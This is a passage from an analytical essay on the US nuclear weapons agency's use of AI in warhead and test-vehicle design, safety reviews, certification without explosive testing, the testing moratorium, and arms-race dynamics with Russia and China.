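The cost figure also seems to be about manufacturing. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, said the laboratory was "producing these vehicles in weeks, at 15 times lower costs than traditional methods". Neither she nor NNSA gave a cost in dollars or named the older vehicles in the comparison. Turner told SIGNAL Media that Sandia has comparison data from similar projects, so the figure may well be right. But NNSA and its own laboratory chose the baseline, and outsiders can't check it.

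No one has separated AI's contribution from that of 3D printing. The team printed the vehicle's body in less than six days, as seven nested pieces made all at once, using a heat-resistant nickel alloy called Inconel. Turner said that with standard manufacturing the job "would take us forever", which suggests that much of the speed came from the printer. Sandia could measure AI's contribution by having engineers design a similar vehicle without AI and printing it on the same machine.

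Aires Tide probably also went faster because it was a flagship project backed by three laboratories and a production plant, and because Sandia built it as a demonstrator, which did not have to meet the requirements for a production weapon. Turner said that one of the main difficulties was getting the sites to share design files, which a better language model wouldn't fix. The work began in October, before Trump signed the Genesis order, and El Capitan, Venado and o3 were already in place, so the project is better evidence for the laboratories' earlier investments than for the new programme.

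NNSA reports two successful flight tests in which scientists dropped "the vehicle" from 32,000 feet over Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Sandia describes a half-scale version in its account of the 19 May test, and SIGNAL Media reports that both vehicles were smaller than the 11-foot cone displayed in Washington and were released from a hydrogen balloon. Readers could easily take NNSA's wording to mean the displayed cone. Aerospace Testing International printed the NNSA and Sandia accounts together without reconciling them. The vehicles had flight controls to keep them stable and sensors for shock and vibration, and the team recovered one of the two.

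The balloon drops also reveal little about how the design would handle the heat of re-entry. Even with no air resistance, an object falling from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres a second, whereas a long-range missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000 metres a second. The tests are closer to what a bomb dropped from an aircraft goes through.

Even so, within eight months engineers were flying smaller versions of a structure that AI had helped design. That is a useful result for test hardware, where a mistake means losing only a cone and some sensors.

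### The officials' case for speed

Williams wants NNSA to produce weapons much faster. The B61-12 bomb programme began in 2008 and delivered its first unit in 2021, and an upgrade to the W88 missile warhead took from 2012 to the end of 2025. He called the B61-12 timeline "unacceptable" and blamed a "stewardship mindset" for both. An NNSA team now aims to field new weapons within five years instead of ten or more. Williams reasons that a weapon can influence an adversary's decisions only if it is ready in time. He also argues that this is a race for capabilities and not an arms race, but whether that is true depends on how Russia and China respond.

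David Beck, who now runs NNSA's weapons programmes, made a similar case to the Senate before his confirmation (The Washington Times, 2025). He expected AI to become "indispensable" for finding materials, optimising designs and manufacturing parts, and said it could keep the United States ahead of its adversaries in designing and making nuclear weapons. His objectives for the end of 2028 include measurable reductions in cost, schedule and risk. In Fox News' *Trump admin unveils 11-foot-tall, AI-designed nuclear test flight vehicle* (2026), Williams compared Aires Tide to the Manhattan Project and said there was "no question" that there was an AI capabilities race with China.

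The argument from cost is more modest and more persuasive. If test vehicles are much cheaper, Sandia can fly more of them and learn more about the warheads the country already has. Someone who opposes every new warhead could still want that data, because it reduces the uncertainty (U) about existing ones.

The evidence that AI will speed up whole warhead programmes is much weaker. Williams's best examples of faster work are the B61-13 bomb, whose first unit came almost a year early, and a major part of the W80-4 warhead, which came 18 months early, but he credits neither result to AI. He credits the B61-13 result to staff who worked with urgency and managers who told them to "accept heightened programmatic risk", which means a greater chance of missing cost, schedule or performance targets, not a greater chance of an accident.

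Design is also only part of a warhead programme. If a 13-year programme spends three years on design and AI makes that stage seven times faster, design would take about five months, but the programme would still take more than ten years. To finish in five years, NNSA would also have to speed up testing, certification, production and safety reviews.

DOE's materials challenge aims to "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing" by catching faults during manufacture. Reducing that testing could be sensible where sensors can measure the fault directly, as in Sandia's ceramic inspections, but it is riskier where the sensors miss something that only a full test would reveal.

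### Safety reviews and public oversight

The Department of Energy's February challenge on safety paperwork has "removing red tape" in its title. In it, the department calls safety rules at hazardous sites mostly well-intended but no longer compatible with the urgency of NNSA's mission. It proposes language models and agents that would read the rules, automate safety analyses and draft work plans, cutting planning and documentation time by more than half.

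Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group near Livermore, objects to this kind of use because an AI tool might miss a hazard, rely on an outdated record or present an answer as more certain than it is. At a site with radioactive material and high explosives, such an error could leave workers with the wrong protective equipment or lead to approval of a job that should not go ahead. The group also worries that software which schedules experiments for speed will not account for limits that the staff know about, such as worn equipment, a shortage of trained people or other work in the same area. In a letter to the *Pleasanton Weekly*, the Livermore resident Felicia Ziomek objected that DOE talks "as though faster always means better", which she says is not true at a weapons laboratory (Ziomek).

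The group argues that AI could cause an accident at a laboratory but doesn't cite one that it has caused. DOE reasonably replies that the present process is slow and fragmented, which can also compromise safety. A tool that finds every rule relevant to a job might catch one that a tired engineer forgot. Safety could improve if reviewers spend the saved time inspecting the building, but a target of halving the planning time gives managers a reason to shorten the schedule instead.

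Secrecy makes this harder to judge from outside. Tri-Valley CAREs points out that public oversight relies on documents such as safety analyses and environmental reviews, while AI-assisted decisions may depend on classified data, proprietary software and model outputs the public never sees. About 89% of Livermore's requested budget for fiscal 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities, and much of that work was already secret. But with AI, even an official with full clearance may be unable to find out why a commercial model left a hazard out of its summary.

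The laboratories and NNSA promise that people will stay in charge. LLNL emphasises "trust, validation and responsible use". Williams writes that AI can support human decision-makers but never replace them. In the longer list of challenges, the Department of Energy promises "human-supervised" AI, with weapon professionals responsible for the most serious technical judgements. None of these commitments specifies what a reviewer must check or how much time they get.

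The red-tape challenge was more specific, calling for a full record of every search, analysis and decision, and for ways to test the AI's outputs. With that record, an investigator could at least find the document the software had misread. But the challenge set no acceptable error rate and required no reviewer from outside the programme. The longer list doesn't include this challenge by name. DOE promises traceable design choices in that list's weapons challenges but doesn't mention audit logs there. It may be continuing the safety work under another heading.

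Tri-Valley CAREs asks for clear rules on when staff can use AI, independent verification, a written account of the uncertainty, and accountability for bad recommendations. These requests are reasonable, and NNSA could publish general rules without revealing weapons data. Ziomek's demand for an independent safety review of every high-risk decision would be harder to meet because it would require a definition of high risk and enough cleared reviewers, though it would make sense to start with jobs where a mistake could injure someone.

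Human review is also less effective when software filters what the reviewer sees. The AI agents for plutonium purification would "deliver only the best options to scientists for review". A scientist who sees only that list can reject a bad option but can't tell whether a safer one was left out. For Aires Tide, the same arrangement risked little more than a worse test vehicle. For plutonium purification, scientists would also need to see some of the rejected methods and the reasons given for rejecting them.

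## New warheads, nuclear testing and competition with Russia and China

NNSA wants to develop whole weapons faster, as well as test vehicles like Aires Tide. In April, Brandon Williams told a House subcommittee that NNSA "will no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons (*Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, 2026).

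For fiscal 2027, NNSA requested $499 million for Rapid and Advanced Capabilities, a programme that assesses, designs and builds prototypes of new weapons. The offices it replaces received $305 million the year before, according to *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, an Arms Control Association article by Liang (2026). NNSA has also set up a rapid capabilities team, which is supposed to demonstrate a novel system within two years and give the military a usable version within another two.

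Liang also found that the request includes a new $100 million "futures program", which appears to cover three novel weapons. One is an air-delivered weapon that the Air Force has begun work on, probably a bomb for destroying deeply buried bunkers. The other two may be a warhead called the WXX, which last year's budget linked to "next generation re-entry capabilities", and a future warhead for use at sea. Liang inferred these identities from budget labels and earlier studies, so they could be wrong.

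The $499 million is less than 2% of the $27.44 billion NNSA requested for weapons activities, but weapons cost little while they are still being studied. The W93, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, would cost $1.1 billion in fiscal 2027 alone as it moves into development engineering. Designers also choose at the study stage how far to depart from warheads the United States has already tested.

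### What Congress has decided

Congress sets out what NNSA may do in authorisation bills and provides the money in appropriations bills. The Congressional Research Service reports that by mid-July the armed services committees of both chambers had backed roughly the full request. House appropriators had offered $22.07 billion for weapons activities, 20% less than NNSA wanted. They objected to the cost, not to new warheads or AI, citing limited resources and $2.61 billion that NNSA had not yet committed. Their figure would still be about 8% above the regular appropriation for 2026.

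The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would go further than the request by authorising up to two "new or modified" nuclear weapons and the vehicles to deliver them. The committee also asked for an audit of the W93 programme and told NNSA to brief Congress on its use of AI in weapons design and stockpile stewardship, and separately on its readiness to carry out an explosive nuclear test. The AI briefing could be useful if members ask which projects maintain existing warheads and which explore new ones, because outsiders can't tell.

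None of this was law by July. The House passed its version of the defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Chris Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). On 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its energy and water bill, which funds NNSA. Four days later it was still publishing other spending bills, and described this as a step towards completing the process (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

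### Designing a warhead without testing it

A "new weapon" may contain an old nuclear explosive. In a refurbishment such as the W80-4, engineers replace ageing parts but keep an explosive that the laboratories tested before 1992, so analysts can compare any change with a version that worked.

Designers can also combine nuclear components that each worked in past tests, or closely resemble ones that did, into a warhead that has never been tested as a whole. The W93 seems to be such a warhead. NNSA and the Pentagon have said that its main nuclear components will draw on designs already deployed or tested, and that they can certify it without an explosive test. Williams expects production to start in the mid-2030s.

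The hardest case is a nuclear explosive unlike any the country has tested. The budget labels don't show whether any of the three possible new weapons would need one. A bunker-busting bomb might not. In the 1990s the United States made an earth-penetrating version of the B61 largely by putting an existing nuclear explosive in a stronger case.

An invented example shows why distance from past tests matters. Suppose a tested warhead has a margin (M) of 20 and an uncertainty (U) of 10, so M/U is 2. Suppose also that each step away from tested designs adds 5 to a separate, independent error. After d steps the uncertainty is

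U = √(10² + (5d)²)

Two steps away, U is about 14 and M/U falls to 1.4. Four steps away, U is about 22 and M/U is 0.9, which is too low for confidence.

The designer could choose a heavier or less efficient weapon with more margin. With a margin of 40, the warhead four steps away would have a ratio of 1.8, almost as good as the original. AI is well suited to searching for designs like this. But the 1.8 assumes an error of 5 per step. If the error were 10 per step, U would be about 41 and the ratio would drop below 1 again. For a real warhead, the surest way to learn how quickly the error grows is to explode some new designs. A surrogate model can't show this, because it inherits the codes' errors.

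The United States has already considered certifying a new warhead without an explosive test. In the mid-2000s NNSA proposed the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which would give up some of the compactness of Cold War weapons in exchange for larger margins, better safety and easier manufacture. NNSA chose a Livermore design in 2007. That year JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government, reviewed the plan, found that certification was not yet assured, and called for more experiments, analysis and outside review. Congress refused to fund the warhead for fiscal 2008, partly because members wanted to see a nuclear strategy first, and the Obama administration dropped it before anyone established whether the laboratories could certify it.

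Later reviews weakened the argument that warheads should be replaced to keep the stockpile reliable. JASON concluded in 2009 that the kind of refurbishment NNSA was already doing could extend the lives of existing warheads for decades, with no expected loss of confidence. In 2012 a National Academies committee found that the United States could keep its stockpile safe and reliable without explosive tests, provided it paid for the scientists and facilities. Neither conclusion depended on modern AI. So officials who want an untested design need a military reason for it, such as a target that existing warheads can't destroy.

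The laboratories have better tools than they had in 2007. Williams told Congress that a NIF shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, almost three times the yield of the first ignition shot, and that NNSA is building two new facilities in Nevada for subcritical experiments. These experiments help physicists correct their codes. But 8.6 megajoules equals about two kilograms of TNT, and a 100-kiloton warhead releases roughly 50 million times as much energy.

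AI could help a lot with a warhead like the W93, because designers stay close to tested components and can check many of the differences by experiment. For designs further from past tests, AI can produce promising candidates much faster than anyone can establish that they would work. Certifying one of these without a nuclear test would still depend on expert judgement about how wrong the simulation codes might be.

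### Two effects on the pressure to test

Better simulation can remove a reason to test. If AI helps the laboratories find and understand problems caused by ageing sooner, the laboratories can keep telling presidents that the stockpile doesn't need explosive tests.

The United States also has a selfish reason to keep its moratorium on testing, even if it cares only about staying ahead of China. Experts told Defense News that if it resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up in nuclear knowledge (Losey, *Experts*, 2025). The United States carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, and a new round of tests worldwide would reduce the advantage its records give it.

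A new warhead could also create pressure to test some years after it enters service. Suppose NNSA deploys an untested design because its models predict it will work, and ten years later an inspection finds an unexpected change in a part. For an older warhead, physicists could start from a version that had worked when tested. For the new one, they would have only the models, which might give conflicting results. Someone would then tell the president that a single test could settle whether the warhead still works, and that advice would be harder to resist if NNSA had already dismantled the older warhead.

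No US case shows this happening, because the country has not deployed an untested nuclear explosive since 1992. But the mechanism is plausible, and applies much more to new designs than to refurbished ones. NNSA could get most of the benefit of AI and avoid most of this risk by keeping new warheads close to tested designs. If it departed further from those designs, it could keep the older warheads in reserve until it had long experience with the replacement, though that would cost money and tie up plutonium.

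### The testing norm in late 2026

At the end of October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so all the time in many ways. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests, others to mean missile tests. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clear this up. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions.

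A year later the moratorium still appeared to be holding. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said on 9 October 2026 that no state was openly violating the test-ban treaty. He put the number of signatories at 188 in these remarks, which the association published as *The CTBT at 30* (2026). A 179th state had recently ratified the treaty, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

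The United States accuses Russia and China of secretly conducting very small nuclear explosions, including a Chinese one at the Lop Nur test site in June 2020. Williams told Congress that State Department reporting indicates China has carried out explosive tests and tried to hide them. Lederer reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) that Russia and China deny the accusations. Kimball said that nobody has independently confirmed the accusations and that the monitoring data from Lop Nur are inconclusive.

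The data on possible small nuclear tests may remain inconclusive. A very small nuclear explosion can look like a chemical explosion or a minor earthquake, and a country can muffle the shock by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States has exploded conventional charges in a tunnel to learn how to detect such tests, which suggests that the US government wants better evidence than it has.

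In late 2025, Russia and the United States both threatened to resume nuclear testing. Kommersant reports that the Russian government blames Washington for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's failure to take effect, and that the Trump administration's approach has put the voluntary moratorium in doubt. In November 2026 Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's preparatory organisation, warned that any country resuming tests or testing for the first time could set off a "domino effect" that gets out of control. The Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported his warning in *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织：恢复核试验可能引发“多米诺骨牌效应”* (2026).

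Trump's phrase "on an equal basis" is risky because, if it means matching whatever rivals do in secret, the United States could break the moratorium over unproven explosions. Kimball argues that even if China did test in 2020, an American test would be a strategic disaster. He wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures that would let others check activity at their test sites.

That proposal becomes more useful as the laboratories rely more on simulation. They need subcritical experiments to check their models, and the new Nevada facilities will allow more of these experiments. Foreign intelligence services may be as suspicious of a busy American test site as Washington is of Lop Nur.

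### An arms race or a capabilities race

Williams wants NNSA to devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those it already plans to build. He calls this a "capabilities race" rather than an arms race. He argues that rivals have less reason to introduce novel weapons if the United States can field tailored ones quickly, because any advantage they gained would not last.

This argument is serious because a country that could build a new weapon in four years might not need to deploy one in advance, or might keep fewer warheads as insurance against surprises. Some independent experts see a similar possibility. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists and listed "deterrence resilience and arms race stability" among the opportunities that new commercial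 technologies offer. They recommend that nuclear modernisation emphasise innovation over replacing Cold War systems. But the study covers emerging technology broadly, and they stress that it is not a consensus view, so it only loosely supports faster warhead design.

The weak point in Williams's argument is that a rival can't easily tell whether a country that is able to build weapons plans to build them. NNSA is also asking for more than the ability to build them, since its team is supposed to produce prototypes and then weapons the military can use. A Russian or Chinese planner who sees this would be prudent to prepare for those weapons. American officials reason the same way when they cite China's growing arsenal as a reason to expand their own programmes.

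Russia developed what Williams calls "exotic, destabilizing weapons", and China expanded its arsenal, while the United States had excellent laboratories and had conducted far more nuclear tests than China. This suggests that scientific superiority alone doesn't discourage rivals. Williams could answer that US programmes took more than ten years then, so rivals had no reason to fear a quick response. Nobody has yet tested whether scientific superiority combined with a quick response would discourage them, and if he is wrong, all sides would end up with more kinds of nuclear weapon.

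New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Under the cap, a faster design process could change the kinds of warhead a country deployed on its long-range forces, but could not raise the total above 1,550. Now it could also contribute to an increase beyond that number.

Each side blames the other for the lack of a replacement, though both complaints can be true. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the Trump administration promised a new era of multilateral arms control but has not engaged constructively with Russia or China. Williams says that China has repeatedly refused to join talks that Trump supports.

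AI affects the variety of warheads more than their number, because new warheads need plutonium pits as well as designs. NNSA wants Los Alamos to have made at least 100 pits by the end of 2028. National policy is still to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, but in April NNSA published a draft environmental study of making up to 80 a year at Los Alamos and 125 at Savannah River. A change in national policy on pit production would be a clearer sign of a race to build more warheads than any announcement about AI.

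Russian and Chinese use of AI in weapons science is a separate matter from the size of their arsenals. The threats Williams listed at the start of his April testimony include new Russian weapons, a Chinese arsenal that could pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, and alleged Chinese tests, but none involves AI in a foreign weapons laboratory. Some evidence points to China's capacity for such work. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the country's main nuclear weapons institute had repeatedly bought Nvidia and Intel chips despite US export restrictions. The institute could use those chips for AI, but also for ordinary simulation.

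Weapons scientists in Russia and China have probably explored machine learning. But the claim that the United States must adopt AI quickly because its rivals are ahead, or close behind, needs evidence of what those rivals have achieved with it. China's warhead numbers are not such evidence, since China could expand its arsenal with conventional methods.

### Where arms-control specialists disagree

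Many arms-control specialists worry more about AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons than about AI in their design. In a September 2026 editorial mostly about command and control, Kimball warns that AI could shorten the time leaders have to think, narrow the options they consider and give them confident but wrong information. In July, Jason Pruet, who used to run the Los Alamos AI office and now works for OpenAI, joined Kimball on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems.

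The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records a similar ranking. More than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks met in Washington in February and discussed eight uses of AI in nuclear systems, from maintenance to launch decisions. Participants thought that research and development, including simulations of nuclear explosions, ageing and safety, "may be less risky". They saw potentially extreme risks in AI that supports decisions to use nuclear weapons.

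Ranking the uses this way is reasonable when the worry is an accidental or hasty nuclear war. People have years to find a mistake in a warhead simulation, but may have only minutes to catch a false warning of attack. But the ranking doesn't settle whether AI should help design new warheads. An AI-designed weapon could work perfectly and still prompt a rival to build its own, or lead to pressure for a test. That harm would come from government decisions made over many years.

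In its policy options, the federation recommends giving priority to lower-risk applications, such as maintenance, helping to verify agreements and finding cyber vulnerabilities, rather than approving research uses in general. New warhead design is not among these priorities. The federation also calls for a dedicated testing regime for AI in nuclear-related systems, including models on isolated computers like Venado.
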